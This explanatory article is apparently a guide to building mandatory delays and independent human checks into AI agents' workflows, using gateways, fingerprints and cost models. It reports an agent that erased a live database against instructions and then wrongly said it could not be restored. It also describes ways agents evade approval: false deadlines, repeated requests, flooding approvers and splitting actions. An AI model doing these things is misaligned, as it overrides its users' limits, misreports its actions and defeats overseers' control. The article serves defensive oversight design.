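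The example also assumes that people try as hard together as they do alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which participants monitored an automated system either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to count each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures. Together, the pair did no better than one person working alone. Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing. If the two readers in the example became 25% less likely to catch the requests they could have caught, 41% of harmful requests would get through, almost as many as with one reader.

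People can also loaf when they work with machines. *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, a column on later research from Berlin, reports that people who inspected parts after a robot had checked them found about 20% fewer defects. An engineer who knows that an automated check has already passed a request might likewise review it less carefully.

In the 2018 experiments, paired participants who expected feedback on their individual performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pair together did better than one person. An employer could reproduce this by recording each approver's decisions separately and telling her how many planted test requests she missed.

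The second approver should therefore see the task and the proposed action, but neither the agent's summary nor the first approver's decision. She should also check the action herself, using a different source where possible. Ideally, she is someone the agent has not contacted and cannot contact during the delay. Both approvers should record their decisions before discussing them, because a second approver who first hears "it looks fine to me, can you just confirm?" is no longer checking independently. If they disagree, the action should stay blocked while they compare what they found.

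## How to build a delay into an agent's workflow

These checks are useful only if the action waits while people make them, and telling an agent to wait doesn't guarantee that it will. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, describes a July 2025 case in which a user of the coding platform Replit had repeatedly told an agent not to change anything. The agent still had access to the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It erased the database and then wrongly said that nobody could restore it.

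The delay therefore has to be part of a gateway, which is software that sits between the agent and the database. Only the gateway has the database password, so the agent has to submit a request and wait for the result.

### The procedure

The steps below create a waiting period. They combine features of several existing designs, and no experiment has tested the whole sequence.

1. Classify the action. Fixed rules in the gateway decide whether it must wait.
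2. Freeze the request. The gateway saves the exact command, its target and the conditions it depends on, and computes a fingerprint of them.
3. Start a timer on the gateway's own clock, which the agent can't alter.
4. Notify the approver at the same moment, in neutral wording that the gateway has written.
5. Collect checks. The approver and any second approver record their own judgements and what they found.
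6. Accept a refusal at any time, but an approval only after the timer ends.
7. Just before execution, compute the fingerprint again and recheck the conditions.
8. Execute the saved request once, and mark the approval as used.
9. Record the request, the decision, the checks and the actual result.
10. If no decision arrives by a set time, refuse the request.

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard function calculates from the request. The same request always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a different one. If D is the delay and E is how long an approval stays valid, the gateway runs an approved request only if all of these hold:

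time of approval ≥ start + D

time of execution ≤ time of approval + E

hash at execution = hash at start

the conditions still hold, and nobody has used the approval before

The first step uses fixed rules because hostile text in a request can manipulate a language model. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that such text could lead a model to classify the request as low-risk. A model can still assess the risk, provided that fixed rules check its assessment.

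### The ten-minute request by the clock

Suppose the agent in the billing example wants to delete a table of old invoices, and the company delays every such deletion by thirty minutes.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 14:00 | The agent requests the deletion and says that the disk will fill up and payments will fail at 14:10. The gateway saves the command, computes its fingerprint, starts the timer and notifies the engineer. |
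| 14:02 | She reads: "This action will delete the table of old invoices (48,000 rows). You can refuse now or approve from 14:30." She writes that she would approve only if nothing uses the table and a backup works. |
| 14:06 | The gateway shows her the agent's reasons and its deadline. |
| 14:08 | She looks at the disk monitor, which the agent can't write to, and finds plenty of space. |
| 14:10 | The stated deadline passes, and payments continue. |
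| 14:20 | A colleague who hasn't seen the agent's reasons finds that nothing has read the table since January. He restores some of its rows from the backup to a test system. |
| 14:30 | The "approve" button starts working. |
| 14:33 | She approves. The gateway finds that the fingerprint matches, that nothing has started using the table and that the backup still exists. It deletes the table. |
| 14:34 | The gateway confirms that the table is gone and records everything, including the false deadline. |

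The agent was wrong about the deadline but right about the table, and the delay let the engineer judge the two separately. If a program had started reading the table at 14:25, the recheck at 14:33 would have stopped the deletion despite her approval. If she had been at lunch, the request would have expired. If the disk really had been filling up, payments would have failed at 14:10 unless the company had a way to bypass the delay in an emergency.

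### Approving one exact action

Without the fingerprint, the engineer could spend thirty minutes checking one action and the gateway could then run a different one. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) addresses the same problem for agents that work through a web browser, where a malicious page can show one recipient while a person approves a payment, then substitute another as the browser sends it. This substitution defeated an ordinary approval step outright. The design records the approved recipient and amount, compares them with what the browser is about to send, and asks for approval again if they differ.

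The UT Austin lecture states the general rule that an approval should cover one exact action, never a goal. In its example, a teacher who approves a make-up quiz approves the particular students, the opening and closing times, and a fingerprint of the questions. When an agent asks to run a script, the fingerprint has to cover the script's contents as well as the command, because someone can rewrite the script without changing the command.

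In the lecture's sample code, an approval works once and expires after 15 minutes. This suits a waiting period before approval, since the action runs as soon as the engineer approves it. With a thirty-minute hold after approval, the approval would expire before the action could run, so the 15 minutes would have to start when the hold ends.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway that works this way. The gateway puts each tool call into a standard form, writes the approval notice from that form, has the approver's phone sign the fingerprint, and runs only the stored call. The paper reports that using a phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the same computer. It also reports that approval couldn't stop actions that the rules already allowed without asking, so a mistake in the first step of the procedure undermines all the others.

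A matching fingerprint proves only that the approved action and the executed action are the same. The engineer may still have misunderstood what she approved.

### Delays that software already offers

Companies can build most of this from existing tools. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a wait timer that delays the release of new software by one minute to 30 days. A company can also name up to six reviewers, one of whom must approve the release, and can stop whoever started a release from approving it. This last option is useful if an agent works under an engineer's account, because then neither of them can approve the agent's release. Administrators can bypass all of these rules by default, so a company that wants a mandatory delay has to turn that off.

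The GitHub timer delays the release and not the reviewer's decision. If she approves in the first minute, it acts as a hold.

Other platforms let a workflow pause for a long time but don't set a minimum wait. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a workflow that can wait months for approval without keeping the agent running. Its sample code sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. AWS recommends a workflow that pauses, issues a token, and continues only when a separate approval application sends the token back. If nobody answers in time, the workflow should normally block the action. On both platforms, a person can approve as soon as the request arrives, so a developer has to add the waiting period. On AWS, for instance, the approval application could hold the token for thirty minutes before returning it.

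Time locks in smart contracts come closest to a complete mandatory delay. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and often controls other people's money, and its users may vote on changes to it. After a vote, a time lock stores the exact change and prevents it from running until a fixed period has passed. Users who object can withdraw their money in the meantime, and some time locks let a designated group cancel the change. A time lock is a hold, so the change goes ahead even if nobody reviews it.

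### What package cooldowns prevent

The best measurements of a delay in software come from rules about installing new packages, the ready-made code that developers use to build programs. An attacker who steals a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version of a popular package, and automatic tools may install it within minutes. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were online for roughly two hours. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits at least three days before proposing a new version, except for security updates.

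In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and involved 41 malicious releases. Half were online for 3.1 hours or less. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports an earlier count by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten attacks had a window of opportunity of less than a week.

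These figures probably overstate how well the delay works. They cover attacks that somebody discovered and wrote up, so slow, well-hidden ones are less likely to appear. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor, sabotage by a maintainer, or a compromised build system. Attackers could also program their code to wait out the delay.

The strictness of the rule matters too. Santos-Grueiro notes that pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, now has a one-day delay by default, but installs a newer release if no version is old enough. Users get a strict delay only if they set one themselves. Few projects seem to seek out such settings. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot before it had a three-day default, 135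 had adopted a cooldown in the feature's first ten months. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool. Companies that use agents may likewise keep whatever delay their platform comes with.

Package cooldowns work because maintainers, security researchers and automated scanners examine popular releases within hours, so a project benefits from their work just by waiting. Nobody outside the company will examine the engineer's database request. Thirty minutes of waiting would have revealed much less if a colleague hadn't checked the access records at 14:20. The 36 of 41 figure is therefore good evidence for a delay during which somebody checks, but little evidence for a delay alone.

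### Proposals made for agents

Several proposals apply delays directly to agents. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Temporal Patterns*, a collection of designs for limiting what agents can do, includes a "Cooling Off Period" meant to defeat manipulation through urgency. The action waits for between 15 minutes and 24 hours, depending on the stakes, and people are notified and can cancel it. It runs only after a final confirmation, which avoids the usual weakness of holds, that an action goes ahead if nobody cancels it.

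The pattern also monitors urgency. It flags anyone who marks more than half of their requests as urgent, requires an explanation when the urgency doesn't fit the action, and applies extra scrutiny to requests that arrive just before their deadline. These ideas are sensible, but the framework offers no test results to support its claim that the delay "defeats urgency-based manipulation."

A more detailed proposal is before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) specifies what a gateway should do when an agent needs a human decision. The gateway signs each request and blocks changes until the person decides. Anyone relying on an approval must check both the approver's signature and the gateway's, because only the gateway's covers the details of the action. The proposal sets time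 limits for answering, but no minimum time before approval. Its only compulsory wait is a rest period for approvers who seem tired.

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a submission doesn't mean the organisation supports it. In June 2026, the IETF listed Sato's draft as an individual document with no publication stream. The current version, 07, expires on 5 March 2027. The text is still unsettled. Version 05 left out the body of several sections, including the one on what happens when nobody answers, and version 06 restored them.

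Two related drafts are no further along. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposed a protocol for having a person confirm an agent's decisions, but the draft expired in April 2026. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed receipt that ties a named approver to one exact action. That draft expires on 11 December 2026 unless Schrock renews it. None of the three drafts is a standard that a company could require its suppliers to follow.

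### Weaknesses of the timer

A timer doesn't stop an agent from arguing, as the attack on the open-source project showed. Sato's draft makes the gateway the only channel through which the agent's words can reach the approver during the wait, and hides the list of approvers from the agent. The gateway also replaces urgent or loaded descriptions with its own. It accepts "This action will delete the booking record", but not the same sentence with "unfortunately" added. Software will miss some loaded wording, and the rule fails completely if the agent can email the engineer. A company therefore has to block every other way the agent could reach her, including by asking other agents to write to her.

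An agent that has received a refusal can ask again. Suppose the engineer wrongly approves a particular harmful request 5% of the time. If the agent submits it 20 times and her decisions are independent, the chance that she approves at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Repeated requests succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time against Pollishetty and Cargill's gateway, even though it tied each approval to an exact action. (A model stood in for the human approver, so the rate for real people could be quite different.)

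Limits on repeated requests have to be based on what the action does. After certain refusals, Sato's draft lets an agent resubmit an action only if it describes its goal differently, for example by changing at least 30% of the text. A language model can reword the description in seconds without changing the action. If an agent has been refused permission to delete a table, for example, it would be safer for the gateway to block any further request to delete that table until a person reopens the question, and to show that person the earlier refusals when it blocks a request.

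The rest period in Sato's draft addresses another effect of repetition. The gateway gives the approver a score from 0 to 1, based on factors such as how quickly she decides and whether all her answers are the same. If the score falls below 0.40 and there is another warning sign, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each, the gateway stops accepting her approvals, by default for thirty minutes. An agent could flood her with trivial requests to trigger the rest period and prevent her from approving anything important. To counter this, the gateway raises an alarm and skips the rest period if more than 40% of the requests behind the low score came from one agent session in the past 15 minutes. But then a tired approver keeps approving requests. It would be better to suspend that agent's requests and send the others to a second approver, whom the draft already requires.

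An agent can also avoid a delay by splitting a large action into small ones, perhaps without intending to. If only deletions of more than 1,000 rows have to wait, 60 deletions of 800 rows each would remove all 48,000 old invoices immediately. The Delegation Risk Framework adds up recent actions from the same source and delays them if their combined effect is large. With a running total, the second deletion would exceed the limit. The total has to cover every tool that can delete rows, or the agent could get a fresh allowance by switching tools. In another individual draft, Saha (2026) proposes budgets shared by tools with different names.

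A delay gives the world more time to change before an action runs, and the recheck deals with this only if someone has chosen the right conditions. If the gateway required the whole database to be identical to its state at 14:00, a busy system would never pass. If it checked only that the table still existed, it would miss the program that started reading the table at 14:25. When a condition fails, the UT Austin lecture recommends stopping and preparing a new request, never extending the old approval to cover the changed conditions. The gateway should also lock the table while it rechecks and deletes, so that nothing can change between the two steps.

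Finally, people can get around a delay by routinely starting the timer early. GitHub's timer starts when someone triggers the release, so a team that finds the wait annoying might trigger every release in the morning, in case it needs one. The wait would then be over by the time the reviewer first looks in the afternoon. Asking early is a good habit if the approver can examine the complete request while the timer runs. The gateway should therefore start the timer only once the exact request is available to her, restart it after any change, and let unused requests expire. A stricter version would start the timer when she opens the request, as the experiments on waiting suggest, though requests that arrived while she was away would then take longer to approve.

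### Other work during the wait

A delay of thirty minutes need not cost the agent thirty minutes. If it has other work that doesn't depend on the deletion, the time lost is:

time lost = max(0, delay − independent work available)

During a 30-minute delay, an agent loses ten minutes if it has 20 minutes of work that doesn't depend on the delayed request, and no time if it has an hour of such work. The agent can lose less time by submitting requests with long delays first, as soon as it knows exactly what they will contain.

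The software that runs the agent has to support the delay. AWS warns that an agent on one of its services must wait for reviewers in the background. If the waiting blocks the agent's replies to the service's regular health checks, the service ends the session after 15 minutes, so a thirty-minute delay would never finish. Cloudflare's tool for agents that write code records the pending call and its settings, stops the program, and runs it again from the start after approval. The tool takes the results of finished steps from a log rather than repeating them. Without the log, an agent that had emailed a customer before the pause would send the email again afterwards.

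The gateway also needs a rule for how much to freeze. Sato's draft lets the agent read data and make plans while it waits, but is unclear about what else the agent may do. One passage blocks every change in the agent's session, while another treats each object, such as a booking, as independent. Freezing only the invoices table and whatever depends on it would let the agent fix an unrelated bug in the meantime. Freezing the whole session is safer if nobody has worked out the dependencies, but it holds up more work and gives the team a reason to remove the delay.

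During the delay, the agent should not make live changes that depend on approval. If it spends the thirty minutes rewriting other programs on the assumption that the table will be gone, a refusal at 14:30 would break them or waste the work. This would put real pressure on the engineer to approve, without the agent having said anything to her. The agent can avoid this by preparing the changes on a test copy, as long as it can throw the copy away if she refuses.

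## Which actions should wait, and for how long

An agent can do other work during a few delays a day, but not if every action is delayed. Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds at a stretch without human intervention, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A thirty-minute delay lasts as long as 40 of those stretches, so a company has to choose which actions are worth delaying.

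### Sorting by reversibility and harm

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* classifies actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if they were wrong, and uses the classification to decide which actions need a person's approval. The same two criteria can also determine what kind of delay an action needs.

| | Little harm if wrong | Serious harm if wrong |
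| --- | --- | --- |
| The company can undo it | No delay (restarting a test server) | Cancellation window (publishing a new price list) |
| The company can't undo it | Short hold (emailing one customer) | Waiting period with an independent check (deleting the only copy of a table) |

A ten-minute hold on an email gives the engineer a chance to notice that it has the wrong name on it. She will often not use that chance, just as people who buy from door-to-door sellers rarely use their right to cancel, so a hold suits actions where an occasional miss is tolerable. A miss is not tolerable for the worst actions, so they should require a fresh decision after somebody has checked the facts.

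The cancellation window is the riskiest entry in the table, because the company may be wrong that it can undo the action. Restoring the old price list takes a minute, but the company may have to honour orders placed at the wrong prices. The window also has to last longer than it takes someone to notice the damage. It is safer to count an action as reversible only if someone has recently tested undoing it.

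The same command can belong in different groups at different times. Deleting a table of old invoices, for example, is reversible only while a working backup exists. According to the framework, a classification that is too coarse blocks safe actions, while one that is too fine is hard to maintain. Four groups is fairly coarse, but a company can start there, put anything unclassified in the strictest group, and move actions out as it learns more about them.

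### An illustrative cost model

The table doesn't show how long a delay should last. A simple model helps, although every number below is invented for illustration. For one request and a delay of t hours:

net benefit = pLr(1 − exp(−t/τ)) − kt

- p is the chance that the request is harmful.
- L is the loss if a harmful request runs.
- r is the largest share of harmful requests that the wait can catch, counting only those the approver would otherwise have approved.
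- τ is how quickly checks work, in hours. After τ hours they have caught 63% of what they can ever catch, and after 3τ hours 95%.
- k is the cost of each hour of waiting.

The first part of the formula is the loss that the delay avoids on average, and the second is what the delay costs. Checks find less with each further hour, while the cost per hour stays the same. The best delay, t*, is the point where one more minute costs as much as it saves:

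(pLr/τ) · exp(−t*/τ) = k, which gives t* = τ · ln(pLr/(kτ))

If pLr is below kτ, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best delay is zero.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful (p = 0.001), a harmful one costs $2,000,000, and checks during the wait can catch 60% of them (r = 0.6). Suppose also that τ is four hours and waiting costs $50 an hour. Then pLr is $1,200 and kτ is $200, so t* = 4 × ln 6, or about 7.2 hours. By then the checks have caught five sixths of what they can catch, which saves an average of $1,000 per request. Waiting costs about $360, so the net benefit is about $640 per request.

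The exact length of the delay matters little between four and 12 hours. A four-hour delay has a net benefit of about $560, and a 12-hour delay about $540. Much shorter or longer delays do badly. A 30-minute delay has a net benefit of only about $120, because most of the checks haven't had time to work, and a 24-hour delay is no better than no delay.

If the loss is $20,000 instead of $2,000,000, pLr falls to $12 and no delay is worthwhile. With the other values unchanged, a delay is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds about $333,000.

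Reversibility lowers L. Suppose a mistaken deletion costs $2,000,000 without a backup, but a tested backup would restore the table 99% of the time for $5,000. The average loss is then about $25,000, far too little to justify a delay. Making an action reversible can therefore be better than making it wait. Limits on what the agent can reach have a similar effect. The two-dimensional framework describes nested limits, from an isolated environment for the program to network restrictions and spending caps.

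The thirty-minute delay in the billing example would be about right if checks worked much faster (τ of ten minutes) and a harmful deletion cost about $280,000. The engineer's checks were roughly that fast, since she and her colleague finished them within 20 minutes.

### Why the checks matter more than the hours

The next table changes one value at a time from the $2,000,000 example.

| Change | Best delay | Net benefit per request |
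| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.2 hours | $640 |
| The wait can catch 90% (r = 0.9) | 8.8 hours | $1,160 |
| The wait can catch 30% (r = 0.3) | 4.4 hours | $180 |
| The wait can catch 10% (r = 0.1) | None | $0 |
| Checks work twice as fast (τ = 2) | 5.0 hours | $850 |
| Waiting costs a tenth as much (k = $5) | 16.4 hours | $1,100 |
| Ten times as many harmful requests (p = 0.01) | 16.4 hours | $11,000 |

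In practice, r matters most because it depends so heavily on how the company designs the wait, although halving p or L would reduce the savings just as much. If the engineer spends the time on other work or rereads the agent's summary, r may be close to zero, and the company pays $50 an hour for almost no benefit. A longer delay can't make up for this, because no delay can save more than pLr. An independent check is the most plausible way to raise r.

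Nobody has measured r for approvals of agents' actions. Package cooldowns suggest a high value, but they rely on outsiders to do the checking.

The model also leaves out sound requests that the approver refuses. If the checks lead her to refuse an extra 1% of sound requests, and each of these refusals costs $5,000, the net benefit falls by about $50. That loss is tolerable in the main example, but it would remove more than a quarter of the benefit when r is 0.3.

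Finally, the delay has to run during hours when someone can check. A 7.2-hour hold that begins at 17:00 ends just after midnight, probably before anyone has looked at the request. Counting only working hours solves this, but a request made on Friday evening then waits until Monday.

### When the rate of harmful requests changes

The chance that a request is harmful is hard to estimate because harm is rare. When a review of n requests finds no harmful ones, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n, by a common rule of thumb. A company that finds no harm in a careful review of 300 requests can therefore rule out a rate above about 1%, but not rates much below that. The best delay in the example is over 16 hours at a rate of 1% and zero at 0.01%. The company would need to review about 3,000 requests without finding harm to be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than the 0.1%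 in the example, assuming the reviewers recognise harm when they see it.

A rate measured before the delay began may also be wrong afterwards. If the company delays only payments above $10,000, an attacker who can influence the agent can ask for $9,900 instead. There are signs that British payment fraudsters adapted to new controls in the same way. The agent might also drift towards smaller payments without anyone intending it, if its training or instructions reward finishing quickly.

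If harm shifted to the actions with no delay, the company's records would be misleading. Fewer of the delayed requests would be harmful, which could look like a reason to shorten the delay. To notice the shift, the company would have to review a random sample of the actions that didn't wait.

Adaptation could also help, because attackers have less reason to invent a deadline if it no longer gets a quick approval, and p could then fall across all groups. Or attackers could learn which facts the approver checks and prepare false evidence for those, which would lower r. The model treats all these values as fixed, so a company that uses it should recalculate from time to time.

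### What idle agents cost

The $50 an hour is as much a guess as the other values. Anthropic has published some of the best recent evidence on how long agents wait, though it measures time, not money. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's own workforce and concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude waiting for a person.

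The 80% figure covers interactive sessions, which an employee directs, and includes more than delays from approval steps. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the waiting includes time when the agent needs an instruction, a confirmation of its results or a next step. An agent that finishes its task at noon and gets a new one at two o'clock has therefore been "waiting" for two hours, although no action was delayed.

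Long gaps like this could account for much of the total. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the study excludes waits of more than 30 minutes when it compares agents' working hours with employees', but it is unclear whether the 80% figure excludes them too. If it doesn't, a few forgotten sessions could make up most of the waiting time. With nine waits of two minutes and one of ten hours, for example, the long wait makes up 97% of the total.

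In data on coding agents from SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, people answered within five minutes in 79.6% of waits in Claude sessions and 69.8% of those in sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With either agent, they answered about 95% or more within an hour. The remaining waits were in sessions that people left open for hours or days. A thirty-minute delay would therefore be much longer than an agent usually waits for a person, even where agents are idle most of the time.

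Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A paused agent needs little computing power, and its user can turn to another agent in the meantime. Most of the harm from a delay should therefore fall on people who need the result, such as customers waiting for a working billing system. If nobody needs it before tomorrow, k may be close to zero, and a long delay would then do little harm.

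Delays also add a small processing cost. AI providers temporarily store the part of a conversation that a model has already processed, so that it needn't be processed again for each reply. TraceLab treats the stored copy as probably expired after five minutes. A thirty-minute delay would then mean paying to process the conversation again. Each delay would add this cost only once, however long it lasted.

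The time of the people who do the checking is probably scarcer. Hochstein reports the study's estimates of how long one person, reading 250 words a minute, would need to read everything their agents write in a week: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read all of it, but people this far behind can't also check every request independently.

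The model can easily include the cost of checking as a fixed amount per request. If the engineer and her colleague together spend $100 worth of time on each check, the smallest loss that justifies a delay rises from about $333,000 to about $790,000. A company that counted only the agent's lost time would delay too many actions.

Agents give people little help in deciding which requests deserve attention first. An Anthropic engineer in the study, quoted by Hochstein, compared them to children who sound as alarmed when they need help opening a juice box as when they have a bleeding finger. This is one person's impression, and it concerns requests for attention in general, not false deadlines. But it suggests that agents exaggerate urgency in ordinary work, without an attacker or any intent to manipulate. That is a good reason to sort requests by what the action would do and ignore how urgent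 the agent says it is.

Anthropic is an unusual workplace, so other companies' figures may differ. Its employees use agents far more than most people do, and one of them described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. People under that pressure are likely to resent a mandatory delay even when it does the company little harm.

### What the law requires

The main legal rule on human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of some regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that repairs a billing database probably would not.

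Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs of malfunction
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
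- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it sets no minimum time for a decision. A delay could still help a company comply, since a person with ten seconds to answer can hardly interpret an output correctly or guard against automation bias. A delay alone wouldn't be enough, because waiting doesn't give people these abilities.

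The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, which can exempt some of the most likely users.

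The word "separately" is important because nurses' double-checks were rarely independent. But the Act's introductory text adds that the rule should not cause unnecessary burdens or delays, and that it may be enough for the system to record the two checks in its logs. The legislators wanted a second judgment but also wanted to limit the time it takes. Two officers who each glance at the same pair of photographs for a few seconds might satisfy the rule without adding much protection.

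These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. On that timetable, companies have about a year before the first oversight duties apply.

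No law appears to set a minimum delay before a person may approve an AI agent's action. The closest equivalents are payment rules, which apply regardless of who prepared the payment. If an agent drafts a large transfer from a Singapore bank account and its user approves it, the bank's 24-hour hold should apply as it would if the user had drafted it. Companies can choose what delay, if any, to require before an agent deletes a database, exports customer records or releases software.

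## Real emergencies and exemptions from the delay

If the disk in the billing example really had been filling up, payments would have failed during the thirty-minute delay. A delay with no exemptions will eventually cause harm like this. But if the gateway lifts the delay whenever the agent reports an emergency, the delay won't protect the engineer from an agent that reports a false one.

### A hospital alert that delayed treatment

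A randomised trial in American hospitals tested a nearly absolute block on prescribing two drugs together. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic TMP/Sulfa. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians prescribed them together anyway. The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either the usual phone call or a computer alert that blocked the order (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*).

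The alert read that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need for the TMP/Sulfa". A clinician with an urgent need could phone the pharmacy or enter in the alert window that the TMP/Sulfa was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians can override it only by a deliberately inconvenient method.

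The alert changed prescribing a great deal. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

But four of the 52 patients for whom the alert appeared did not get treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for TMP/Sulfa, two waited one day and three days for warfarin, and a critically ill patient did not get the TMP/Sulfa they should have had to prevent infection. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had initially questioned whether denying the alert to the control group was ethical, because it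 was so sure the alert would work.

The alert already had an exemption for urgent need, but that was not enough. Its wording may have been part of the problem, because it mentioned an urgent need for TMP/Sulfa but not for warfarin, the drug that two of the four patients had to wait for. The trial's measure of success also couldn't detect the problem, because it counted an abandoned order as a success whether the order was dangerous or the patient needed it. Strom and Schinnar say it's unclear whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused.

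*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts. Nearly all reported better prescribing, and the review mentions this trial as an exception. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom concluded that hard alerts should be used "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was an alert to stop a doctor from prescribing a pregnant woman isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects.

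Nobody in the hospital trial was inventing emergencies to get past the alert. The trial is therefore good evidence of the harm a strict block can cause, but it doesn't show how well such a block protects an approver from pressure.

### Breaking the glass

An emergency bypass is a recorded procedure for skipping a mandatory delay when waiting would cause harm. Hospitals and computer security teams call similar procedures "break-glass" access, after the glass people break to reach a fire alarm. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual hospital version. A clinician can override the normal limits on who may read a patient's record but must give a reason, and the system logs the access for later review.

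Organizations traditionally prepared for computing emergencies by giving a few people powerful accounts that always worked. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that such accounts cause the kind of incident they are supposed to fix, and cites a breach at Microsoft in which an attacker used one. It recommends emergency accounts that have no permissions of their own and can only request temporary ones. Several people must approve each request, and using the account alerts the security team at once.

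Two related designs apply the idea to AI agents. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a human operator signs an emergency request with a key that agents cannot access. The gateway checks the signature and a separate emergency policy, then raises an alert and makes a permanent record. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) warns against overrides that bypass the gateway, because they remove the evidence needed to hold anyone accountable. It would send emergency actions through the gateway under stricter conditions than usual, with a narrow scope, a short-lived approval and a required review afterwards.

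For the billing engineer, the bypass should therefore remove only the thirty-minute wait. The gateway should still freeze the exact command, require her approval and recheck the conditions before the command runs, because the agent's proposed solution can be wrong even when the emergency is real.

### How often people use a bypass

Audits of hospital systems show that staff can come to use an emergency bypass routinely. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital whose staff could open records by declaring an exception. Staff did this too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for these to count as exceptions. Checking the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and the stated reasons were so uninformative.

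A warning can deter some people. In 2009, a Portuguese hospital restricted reports containing genetic information to 11 doctors. Anyone else who tried to open one saw a warning and could continue only by giving a reason, and their superiors received a weekly summary. Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, in *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare*, counted 385 attempts by unauthorised users over 15 weeks. The users went ahead in 54% of these attempts and stopped in 46%. Nobody checked whether those who stopped had needed the report, so some may have given up on information they needed, like the clinicians who gave up on a necessary drug.

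The most common reason for going ahead was urgency, one of the preset options on the screen. Choosing it took no more effort than choosing any other, and Farinha and colleagues acknowledge that the reason needs more detail.

The largest audits come from Australia, where clinicians can override a patient's privacy settings in the national health record if there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. The Australian National Audit Office found in 2019 that monthly use of the override had risen from 80 to 205 in eight months. The patient had set a restriction in only 8.2% of cases, and in the rest the clinician could have opened the record normally. Some of those patients may still have been in danger, since a doctor in a hurry might use the override without checking whether she needs it.

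In 2022, clinicians used the override 6,557 times. The OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, surveyed 300 general practices and pharmacies that had used it that year, and 272 replied. Of those that answered a question about their use, 65% said they had not used it. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. When asked why they used the override, over 63% gave no reason that met the emergency rule, but only 5% gave no lawful reason at all. Many said the patient had consented, which can make access lawful but doesn't make it an emergency.

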